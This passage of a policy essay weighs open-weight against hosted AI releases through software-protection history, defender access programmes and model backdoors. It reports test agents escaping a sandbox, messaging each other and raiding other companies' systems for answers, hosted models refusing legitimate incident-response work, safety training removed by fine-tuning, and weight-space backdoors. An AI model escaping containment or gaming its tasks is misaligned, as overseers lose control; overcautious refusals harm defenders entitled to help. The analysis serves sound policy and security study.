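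The framework leaves open how much a single release matters. Tse and colleagues compare a new model with what people can already get, so on their view a model that only repeats existing abilities adds very little risk. Shevlane and Dafoe reject a similar excuse that researchers often give, that somebody else would soon publish the same thing or that their own contribution is small. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Both positions have merit. A frozen copy of a model that adds nothing new gives a misuser no new power. But if every developer reasons that way, each release can look harmless next to the last one while the total risk grows, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

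Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness favours attackers more in AI than in software, but that the balance will vary with the model, its use and which parts the developer releases. In 2023 they judged that open release had so far done much more good than harm, and that existing models probably could not yet contribute to the most extreme harms. They recommended holding back some future highly capable models, at least at first.

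### When the user is the attacker

Software companies have dealt with hostile holders of their programs for decades. Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues (2011), in *Software Protection*, describe the "man-at-the-end" attack, in which the person who operates a computer attacks the software on it. Most computer security assumes that the operator is trustworthy and the enemy is outside. In a man-at-the-end attack, the operator may alter a program, take it apart to learn its secrets, or copy it illegally.

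The defender starts from a very weak position. Falcarin and colleagues assume an adversary who can examine and change everything, including the hardware, and they expect no protected program to survive such an adversary for long. Canavese, Regano and colleagues (2020), in *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process*, point out that the defender cannot rely on any other protection on the attacker's device, because the attacker can switch it off. The defender is left with what is inside the program itself and what runs on a server the defender controls, and a developer that publishes weights gives up the server.

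The victim is often the company that sold the software, which loses some revenue. But Falcarin and colleagues also consider the smart meter, which reports a household's electricity use to the power company. A customer might tamper with the meter to avoid paying, while a terrorist who compromised one could conceivably cause blackouts. The terrorist's attack is more like the misuse of a model, because the people harmed had no part in the sale.

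Copy protection was an early attempt to defend software against the people who held it. Anderson recounts its history in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of the 2020 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*. In the 1980s software companies tried to stop customers from copying programs. Some sold a small device, called a dongle, that had to be plugged into the computer before the program would run. Others hid essential code in a part of the hard disk that ordinary copying would miss. People defeated most of these schemes by going through the program with a debugger, a tool for examining software as it runs, and removing every instruction that checked for the protection. Hobbyists did this for fun and raced to put the unprotected versions online. Even paying customers often used these versions, because they were more reliable and easier to back up. The altered models on Hugging Face are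 closely parallel to these unprotected programs.

Anderson used pay television as an example in his work on open and closed systems. In the early 1990s, the broadcaster Sky scrambled the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could not get the channel legally, so they put considerable energy into breaking the encryption. They would not have welcomed any improvement to Sky's security, because they wanted it to fail.

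In the systems of that period, a set-top box unscrambled the picture using keys from a smartcard, which computed them from messages hidden in the broadcast. When a subscriber stopped paying, the operator broadcast a message that disabled the card. Viewers used programs to block these messages so they could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. One person bought a second-hand PC and recovered an operator's master keys from its disk. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a genuine card but did not shut off when it received the disabling message. By mid-1995, pirate cards were costing Sky 5% of its revenue.

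The operators had several ways to respond:

- They could issue new cards, though a card cost several dollars and they did not want to replace them more than once a year.
- They could broadcast small pieces of code for the cards to run. This updated genuine cards in viewers' homes, and because pirate cards were never perfect copies, the operators could choose code that made them fail.
- One system could shut out a compromised card by changing the keys for everyone else. With ten million customers this took fewer than fifty messages.

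All of this worked because the viewer's box needed a new key from the operator about every half second. The operator could also change the system whenever it chose, and pirates then had to break the new one. The holder of a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. The copy will run for years on a machine with no internet connection, and the developer can't stop it by sending a message or withholding a key.

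In this respect a published model is more like a DVD. The film industry scrambled the films on its discs, and a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, worked out the method and wrote a program to undo it. Lawyers won injunctions against people who put the program online, but the program then appeared on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs, and the industry could not lock the discs it had already sold.

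Most software companies eventually gave up defending programs on customers' machines and moved the programs to their own machines. Anderson predicted in 2008 that this might be the ultimate copy protection, because customers cannot buy such software, use it offline or stay on one version. The same restrictions apply to a hosted AI model.

The comparison is in one way too favorable to models. Canavese and colleagues explain that software protection is usually meant to delay attacks and make them too expensive to be worthwhile, rather than to stop them completely. A company can tolerate some piracy as long as most customers pay. The target of a misused model cannot offset its losses like this. Seger and colleagues point out that a misuser who wants to disrupt critical infrastructure may need to run a model only a few times, if one of those runs finds the right vulnerability.

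### Hosted models, high costs and later releases

Critics of the case against public weights reply that hosted models are not safe either. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the most developed version of this objection in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's own paid fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Gomes argues that since the same attack works on open and hosted models, restricting the release of weights does not fix the underlying weakness.

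The experiment shows that a provider can lose control of what its model does, but not that it loses control of the model itself. A provider can read the examples that a customer uploads for fine-tuning, and it can block the attack for everybody even if it learns of it a year later. These measures aren't automatic, and a careless provider may notice nothing. But the misuser of a hosted model has to worry about what the provider will do next, as a pay-TV pirate did, while someone with a private copy does not. The objection therefore refutes any claim that hosting prevents misuse, but it doesn't refute the point about fixes that arrive too late.

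Public weights also make hosted models easier to attack. Researchers used two open-weight models to develop the automatically generated strings described above, and then found that the strings worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The providers of the hosted models could at least respond once they knew about the strings.

Gomes also argues that restrictions move risky activity to places where nobody can watch it. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their employers had banned. Both suggest that people get around restrictions on things they want, but neither measures what misusers do when a developer withholds a particular model. Still, the Taiwanese operator behind the Acronis case switched to local models after commercial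 ones refused. As long as capable weights are already public, a developer that keeps its own model hosted protects targets from that model, but misusers can still use the public ones.

Gomes does not deny that holders can strip out safeguards, and proposes controlling the hardware instead. AI chips would have to confirm periodically that they were complying with certain rules, and a chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities. This would restore something like the control a pay-TV operator has over its cards. Gomes accepts that chips already in use would stay outside the system for years. The proposal would also reduce openness, because holders who needed regular permission to run a model would not fully control their copies, even if the weights were public. For many holders, that control was the reason for downloading the model.

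Cost is a more practical obstacle to misuse. Withers notes that the largest models are impractical to run or fine-tune on consumer hardware. Tse and colleagues agree that this limits direct alteration of frontier models mostly to well-resourced actors.

But only one team has to pay for the alteration, and everyone who downloads the result pays only to run it. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model, cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Gomes reports that AI hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, the hardware to run a given model would cost about a sixth as much after five years, while the weights would stay the same. High costs reduce the number of misusers at first and give targets some time, which may be valuable, but they do not make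 the copy any easier to correct.

The remaining objection is that the 9,000 hours of later testing are still useful even if the misuser ignores them, because developers learn from one release how to make the next one safer. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that November, gives good reason to believe this. It reports that developers of hosted models often adopt safety techniques from open-weight models, and that open-weight models also benefit from improvements to hosted ones. In the calculation, a new model that inherited every lesson would start at 0.001. In practice it would probably do worse, because training a new model introduces new flaws.

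The next release also gives the developer some of the leverage that pay-TV operators had. Withers expects any one model's weights to matter less as more capable models come out. A misuser who wants the newer abilities has to use the newer model, with whatever safeguards its developer has built in. If the developer has made those safeguards hard to remove, or has kept the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, the misuser may have to choose between an old model that complies with harmful requests and a new one that is better at everything else.

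This helps targets only against future models, and only if the old one becomes obsolete. A copy that can write convincing scams will still be able to do so when better models exist, unless people get better at spotting scams. Tse and colleagues therefore think a release decision should depend partly on whether defences can improve faster than attackers' access to capable models. Those defences are mostly outside the model, controlled by the people a misuser might attack.

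## The case that the target is the defender and needs the weights

On this view, the defender is whoever is under attack. Because the weights are public, the people a misuser might attack can download the same model, which gives them a capable tool that runs on their own machines and that no company can withdraw. A hospital that finds an intruder in its network could use the model to read its logs, find the weakness and write a patch for its own systems, without changing the model.

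Raymond argued that publishing a program makes it better. The argument about targets does not depend on improvement, since a model could help the hospital even if none of its flaws were ever fixed. Misusers' refusal to install fixes therefore does not refute it. But publishing the weights gives the model to misusers as well as the hospital. The case for public weights depends on whether targets gain more from the model than attackers do, and whether targets could get an equally good tool some other way.

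### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run from start to finish by AI agents, models that plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and keys that give access to other services). The company found no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public.

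Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real threats from daily noise, flagged the break-in. Staff closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also had to work out what the agents had done between 9 and 13 July. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), and some of the activity was a decoy.

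Forlini reports that the hosted models that refused much of this work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. After switching to the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own servers, the team could reconstruct the attack, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran in-house, the credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

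Hugging Face did not yet know who the intruder was, or whether the agents used a hosted model or an open-weight one. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters it uses in its products. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the internet.

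OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents working on these rarely gave up. They found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, then looked for the answers on other companies' systems. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among those 198. An OpenAI team had seen some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance.

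OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

### What the intrusion is evidence of

The defender, Hugging Face, needed a model that it could run itself and that would do the work. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact. Other defenders have had similar trouble with refusals. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a team's security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.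 The programmer Simon Willison could not even get Fable 5 to proofread his article about the incident, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). In it, he worries that restrictions meant to make people safer may make them less safe, since Chinese open-weight models appear to have none of them.

Hugging Face says its monitoring system detected the attack, but does not name the model behind that system. It mentions GLM 5.2 only for analysing the log. GLM 5.2 did not stop the attack, though some press accounts give that impression. Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, and does not compare the result with that of a team working by other means.

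Defenders could also get what they need without public weights. A provider could have turned off refusals for a customer it trusted, although Hugging Face would then have had to send the provider the log. A developer could instead give vetted defenders a private copy of the weights, though these could leak, as LLaMA's did.

The intrusion provides no evidence about attackers who use public weights. The main model behind it had never left OpenAI, which had reduced the model's safeguards for a test. No misuser was involved either, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

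Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in how people interpret the incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had opposed restrictions on open models before the attack. Delangue argues in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to get those capabilities to everyone, not only the biggest companies. The company was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

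Forlini quotes David Sacks, who had been the Trump administration's adviser on AI, as saying that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. That is an argument for loosening the safeguards on hosted models, which a developer could do without publishing any weights.

A target also has to be able to run the model. Hugging Face had the servers and staff to do so. One commenter on its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations without such hardware could do the same, and another replied that four small machines would be enough to run GLM 5.2, but gave no test results. A hospital with two IT staff might also find the expertise harder to get than the machines.

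### Tools that serve both sides

Metasploit, a published security tool, packages ready-made attacks on known flaws so that companies can test their own systems, but attackers can use it too. CISA reported in 2024 that the security community generally thinks publishing such tools does defenders more good than harm, partly because many adversaries would get them anyway. It inferred that open AI models could bring similar benefits, though it accepted that nobody can anticipate every use of them.

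CISA was summarising professional opinion and cited no count of attacks that the tools had caused or prevented. Many of the professionals use the tools in their work. But a past attempt by governments to restrict such software supports CISA's view. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts that the controls hindered routine defensive work, such as sharing information about flaws across borders. After researchers and software companies protested, the United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the rule's scope became narrower.

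Happe and colleagues nevertheless give strong reasons to doubt that the precedent extends to AI agents. A traditional tool performs a limited set of actions on a system that a trained person has chosen. An AI agent picks its own actions, so its operator cannot predict them or put a firm limit on their effects, and the operator needs much less skill. Older tools had some of these properties but not all of them, so the limits that remained could make up for those that were lost. Metasploit, for instance, let many more people use ready-made attacks, but its makers curated the attacks and its users chose the targets.

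Happe and colleagues also think that attacking costs less than defending, and conclude that agents favour attackers in the short term. They allow that in the long run the same technology may bring good security testing to organisations that could never afford it. They mention two attacks from 2026. In one, an AI model carried out an entire ransomware operation, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. In the other, somebody used an open-source agent program to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

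These incidents are worse than anything Metasploit could do unaided, and they count against relying on a judgement from 2024. We can't tell from them how often such attacks happen or how many others defenders prevented with the same technology. Happe and colleagues examined the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish and found that attackers mostly used models to speed up familiar work and rarely for novel attacks. But those reports cover hosted models, not private copies of open ones.

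Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 had less potential for misuse than Metasploit, because analysing a company's attack logs mainly helps that company. But a developer cannot release a general-purpose model's weights for log analysis alone, because anyone who downloads them gets all the model's abilities, including any that help with attacks.

### Giving the tool only to defenders

Selective access is the main alternative to publishing the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave companies access to its unreleased Mythos model so they could strengthen their security (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Mythos had quickly found thousands of security holes, and the first 50 or so partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026).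 In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that they included power, water and health care companies and, by one newspaper's account, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the partners had time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious people.

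Anderson's formula gives a rough idea of what a head start is worth. Suppose a target's software has K = 10 and has had 1,000 hours of testing. An attacker who makes one attempt an hour then succeeds at a rate of 10/1,000, or 0.01 an hour. Now suppose a new model lets anyone who has it search four times as fast. If only the attacker has the model, the rate rises to 0.04. Bringing it back to 0.01 takes 4,000 hours of testing in total, or 3,000 more than the target has done. With the model, the target can do the extra testing in 750 hours, which is about a month of continuous work.

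| Who gets the model | Attacker's success rate on the first day | Time for the target to get back to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker only | 0.04 an hour | 3,000 hours |
| Both on the same day | 0.04 an hour | 750 hours |
| The target 750 hours before the attacker | 0.01 an hour | None |

The numbers are illustrative and rest on the assumption that the target repairs every flaw it finds. They support public weights if attackers already have a capable model, because publishing an equally good one cuts the catch-up time of every target that lacks one from 3,000 hours to 750. If attackers do not have one yet, publication itself raises the rate to 0.04, so targets are better off with selective access, in which the developer gives them the model first.

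Either way, the head start is temporary. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Anyone may use Fable, but only approved defenders may use Mythos, and Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Some customers can also benefit from Mythos without being able to give it instructions. For example, a company can have Mythos scan the company's code and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, because someone who receives only a patch cannot steer the model towards an attack.

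OpenAI began vetting security users in February with a pilot announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Its current programme, Daybreak, had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Priority goes to defenders with little money, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Security firms can also use the models on a customer's behalf, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says they do not pass their access on to the customer.

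### Who decides who is a defender

Under selective access, the provider decides who counts as a defender by vetting the person or organisation making the request. A filter on a hosted model screens the request itself. Publishing the weights involves no screening, so every defender and every misuser with enough hardware can run the model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, each with its own rules:

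| Level | Work it covers | Who may apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
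| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants to Anthropic's programme have to prove their identity, and individuals may have to supply a government document and a live photograph. Customers on the free plan cannot join. Anthropic keeps participants' data by default to watch for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Hugging Face saw a benefit in keeping its log to itself, which it would probably have given up by joining. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

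Some genuine defenders will fail these tests. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and whether anyone could compel it to hand over access, according to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page. A hospital in an authoritarian country might fail that test even if its staff are honest. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI lists defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. One company could therefore treat an organisation as a defender while the other considers it a doubtful case.

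Governments also influence who can use a model. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on security work. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the decision. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes the worry that broad restrictions would also disrupt security teams that include non-US citizens.

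The block was short, since Hugging Face was able to try Fable in July. But it showed that even an approved defender can suddenly lose access to a hosted model through no fault of its own. A defender with a downloaded copy of GLM 5.2 would still have had a working model.

Supporters of selective access can reply that these exclusions are necessary to keep misusers out. A vetted user who turns out to be a criminal leaves a record, and the provider can cut that user off. Stricter vetting excludes more criminals but also more real defenders, so the right standard depends on how much harm the model could do.

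### The rules after July 2026

Both companies changed their rules in the months after the intrusion. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme within days, and in August it divided Daybreak into two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says the lower level, Daybreak Blue, supports work that includes incident response and malware analysis. Axios reports that Blue users could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level security guardrails. The upper level, Daybreak Red, provides specialised models for work such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable.

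On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its single level of access with the current three and put incident response in the level that is easiest to join. Anthropic said on its October page that it aimed to decide within seven business days, and its current target for Defense Access is two days.

The intrusion may have sped up these changes, but neither company's announcements show that it caused them. Both had vetting programmes before July, and Anthropic presents the expansion as something it had always intended. OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a more capable model that had reached OpenAI's critical level for hacking ability in tests.

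The new rules would help a company in Hugging Face's position only if it applied in time. The agents were active for about five days. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Graham Helton describes waiting a few days for Anthropic's approval. Even a two-day wait is long when an intruder is inside the network. Many targets will not have applied in advance, because they have no security staff or do not expect an attack.

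Approval does not end the refusals either. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work. A table on OpenAI's help site gives Blue users reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol but standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red users get reduced refusals. An ordinary incident responder therefore has to choose between an older model that will analyze an attack log and a newer one that may refuse.

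With public weights, the target avoids the wait and the refusals but has to trust whoever trained the model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, considers a proposal to ban Chinese models from the United States, which would have left Hugging Face with only the American models it had first tried. Sherman agrees with the ban's supporters that Chinese models could contain backdoors, and an organisation under attack has little time to check for them.

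## The case where the holder is the victim

Most companies are not under attack when they choose a model to download, so they have time to ask whether it contains a backdoor. If it does, the company that runs the model is the victim. A bank or hospital running such a model is both the holder and the defender. It wants to know about flaws, benefits from installing fixes and has no reason to remove a safeguard. This harm belongs to the second of CISA's two classes, harms that the deployer wants to prevent.

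In this case the attacker is upstream of the holder, somewhere between the training data and the download. The software argument applies here as it does to Nginx, because a deployer who finds a flaw can warn the others, and each of them can act on the warning. Later testing therefore makes a deployer's copy safer, although it did nothing to a misuser's frozen copy.

### How a backdoor enters the weights

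The trigger for a backdoor in a model may be as simple as a word or phrase. An attacker can plant the backdoor before, during or after the developer's work.

Developers train models on text and code from much of the internet. An attacker who publishes pages that pair a trigger with bad behaviour may get them into the training data, and the model can learn the pairing. The developer is then a victim too. A dishonest developer or employee can also train the same behaviour in deliberately, or an outsider can alter a model that an honest developer has published and offer it for download as if it were unchanged.

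| Route | Attacker | Does the developer know? | Where a clean replacement could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Someone who supplies or publishes data | No | The developer, after removing the data and retraining |
| Dishonest developer | The developer or an employee | Yes, or one employee does | Probably a different developer |
| File altered after publication | Whoever altered or re-uploaded the file | No | The developer's original file |

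The last route can require very little change to the weights. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, altered roughly 5,600 of the 2.8 billion weights (0.0002%) in Phi-2, a small language model, in less than six minutes. The trigger then made the model print a harmless marker word. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for each next word always matched the original's. Eight prompts are not many, though, and the backdoored version of an older model, GPT-2, differed much more from its original.

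A deployer can check a download against its checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This catches an altered file if the fingerprint comes from the developer. It does not help with the other two routes, because in those the developer's own file already contains the backdoor. As Tanveer explains, a checksum or signature can show where a model came from, but not how it behaves.

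### The XZ Utils backdoor

A famous attack of this kind hit open-source software in 2024. The target was XZ Utils, a set of data-compression tools included in almost every Linux system. A person or group using the name Jia Tan began sending fixes to the project in October 2021. According to CyberScoop, two other personas then complained to the maintainer, Lasse Collin, that updates were too slow, apparently to get Jia Tan appointed alongside him. The complaints succeeded, and Jia Tan gained the authority to change the code. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes more than two years of diligent, useful work before Jia Tan used that authority to plant a backdoor.

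The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not itself need XZ, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) had modified it so that it also loaded part of XZ. On those systems, the backdoor checked for hidden commands from the attacker at the start of a login.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks, he had noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processing power and that a debugging tool was reporting errors. He traced both problems to XZ and announced the result in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). This only partly supports Raymond's slogan. Freund could trace the problems because the software was open, but one portion of the backdoor was only in the packaged release files, so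 a volunteer reading the public code repository would have missed it.

The response was fast. Freund posted his warning at 8:51 a.m. Pacific time on 29 March 2024. By 9:18 another subscriber to the mailing list had asked whether people should go back to releases before 5.6.0, the first version known to be affected. Ten minutes later Anthony Liguori (2024) replied that older files from the project's website might not be safe either, since the attacker clearly had the key used to sign releases. CISA and the software company Red Hat also issued warnings. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, written during the clean-up, reports that distributions contained the problem quickly because it seemed to have reached only their pre-release versions. That was partly luck, as the attackers were very close to getting the backdoor into the main releases of Debian and Red Hat, according to *What we know about the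 xz Utils backdoor* (2024).

The step in the XZ case that would be hardest to reproduce for weights is Freund's discovery of the backdoor. The backdoor was extra code that took noticeable time to run. Altered weights take no extra time, because the model does the same arithmetic with slightly different numbers. Freund could also read the code to see what it did, but nobody can tell what a few thousand changed weights do by reading them. A deployer with a clean copy can at least compare it with the altered one to see which weights differ.

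Warnings work just as well for models. Deployers read the same mailing lists and security advisories, and a site like Hugging Face can take a bad file down. Going back to an earlier version is less certain to work. It works when an outsider has altered the file, because the developer's original is still good. If the training data was poisoned, earlier versions may have been trained on it too. If the developer is dishonest, Liguori's warning about the older files applies to everything the developer has published.

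Distributions, which deliver a project's software to its users, also sent a replacement XZ package to everyone who took their updates. Nobody reliably does this for models, so copies already on companies' servers stay as they are until each company acts.

The last part of the XZ response may be the most useful for models. The security specialist Solar Designer (2024) reported that within three weeks OpenSSH's developers had built in the feature that distributions wanted, so OpenSSH no longer had to load the extra library. That limits the damage from the next bad library, whoever writes it. A deployer can do the same by limiting what a model's output can trigger. Tanveer points out that a model can only write a request to run a command or send a file. Other software carries out or blocks the request, and the deployer controls that software.

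### A bank with a backdoored coding model

Suppose a bank's programmers use a coding model that the bank downloaded and runs on its own servers. The model has a backdoor. When a programmer's prompt mentions a certain payment network, the model tends to write code that doesn't check whether a customer requesting an account's records owns that account. Bank programmers mention this network all the time, and the attacker knows to look for the missing check in banks' apps.

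The bank is invented, but CrowdStrike, a security company, has measured something similar. Its report *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, on 50 coding tasks. The researchers added irrelevant details about the customer to the prompts. The code had severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time without these details, and 27.2% of the time when it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In one test, the model was asked to write code for handling PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote secret values into the code, handled user data insecurely and still claimed to have followed PayPal's best practices. The code was secure when the prompt didn't mention the Tibetan institution.

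CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. It guesses that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line also taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this affected its code. The evidence has weaknesses. Each wording got 250 responses, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra pieces of vulnerable code, and with 121 wordings, chance could produce one or two gaps that large. But mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure, and chance is a less likely explanation for that pattern.

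At these rates the bank would have trouble noticing the backdoor. Of every 1,000 pieces of code that mention the payment network, 272 would be vulnerable, but 190 would have been vulnerable anyway. The backdoor accounts for only 82 of the 272, or 30%, so a programmer who finds a missing check would reasonably take it for an ordinary mistake.

If somebody suspects after the third such mistake that the payment network's name is the cause, the bank can give the model the same tasks with and without the name. It would need about 400 responses to each version for an 80% chance of confirming a real difference of this size. Having its own copy helps, because the model stays the same during the test and the bank needs nobody's permission. If nobody suspects a particular word, finding the cause is much harder, and researchers are still testing ways to do it.

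The bank may then hesitate to warn others, because a warning would reveal that its own apps had holes, and criminals who read it would learn what to look for in other banks' apps. But the bank also depends on other deployers for warnings, and it loses nothing if they fix their copies.

The holder can replace the model or repair it. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), the company Hirundo reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's political training, found that the gap had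 closed, and published the repaired model for anyone to download. On ten other coding tasks, the repaired model produced working apps as often as the original.

This is close to what Raymond's volunteers did for Linux, and it counts against the view of Nobel and colleagues that outsiders can do little more than tinker. But Hirundo sells such repairs, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the news site anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November. Hirundo also knew which political training it wanted to remove, whereas the bank knows of one trigger and cannot be sure it is the only one.

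After the bank installs a clean model, the insecure code that the old one wrote is still running in its apps. Removing the bad version of XZ also removed the backdoor, but here the bank has to find and check all the code the old model wrote. If it never recorded which code that was, it may have to check all the code in its apps.

Other deployers still have the backdoored model. Suppose 1,000 organisations run it, 600 under its original name and 400 as renamed or adapted copies inside other products. The warning reaches all 600 in the first group but only 200 in the second, and 80% of those who hear it act within a month.

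| Deployers | Never learn that the warning applies to them | Learn of it but do not act | Replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with the original name | 0 | 120 | 480 |
| 400 with a renamed copy | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 640 |

These made-up numbers illustrate two separate problems. The 160 are neglectful, like companies that leave old versions of Nginx running. The other 200 would gladly act if they knew which model was in the products they bought. Better labelling would help them, but it wouldn't stop a misuser, who already knows which model is running.

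### Why American companies use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It followed a seven-month investigation of three companies. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the home-rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

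According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report found that companies adopt the models because they are cheap and easy to customise, and they work well. American developers offered few rivals, and their best open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). One question for the investigation was whether American organisations were "forced to choose" between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

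The chairs have several worries, and the evidence for each differs. Criminals have tampered with model files, as Düzgün found on Hugging Face, though the learned weights in those files were harmless. Tanveer's experiment shows that somebody could hide a trigger in the weights. Neither is evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor in a model that American companies use.

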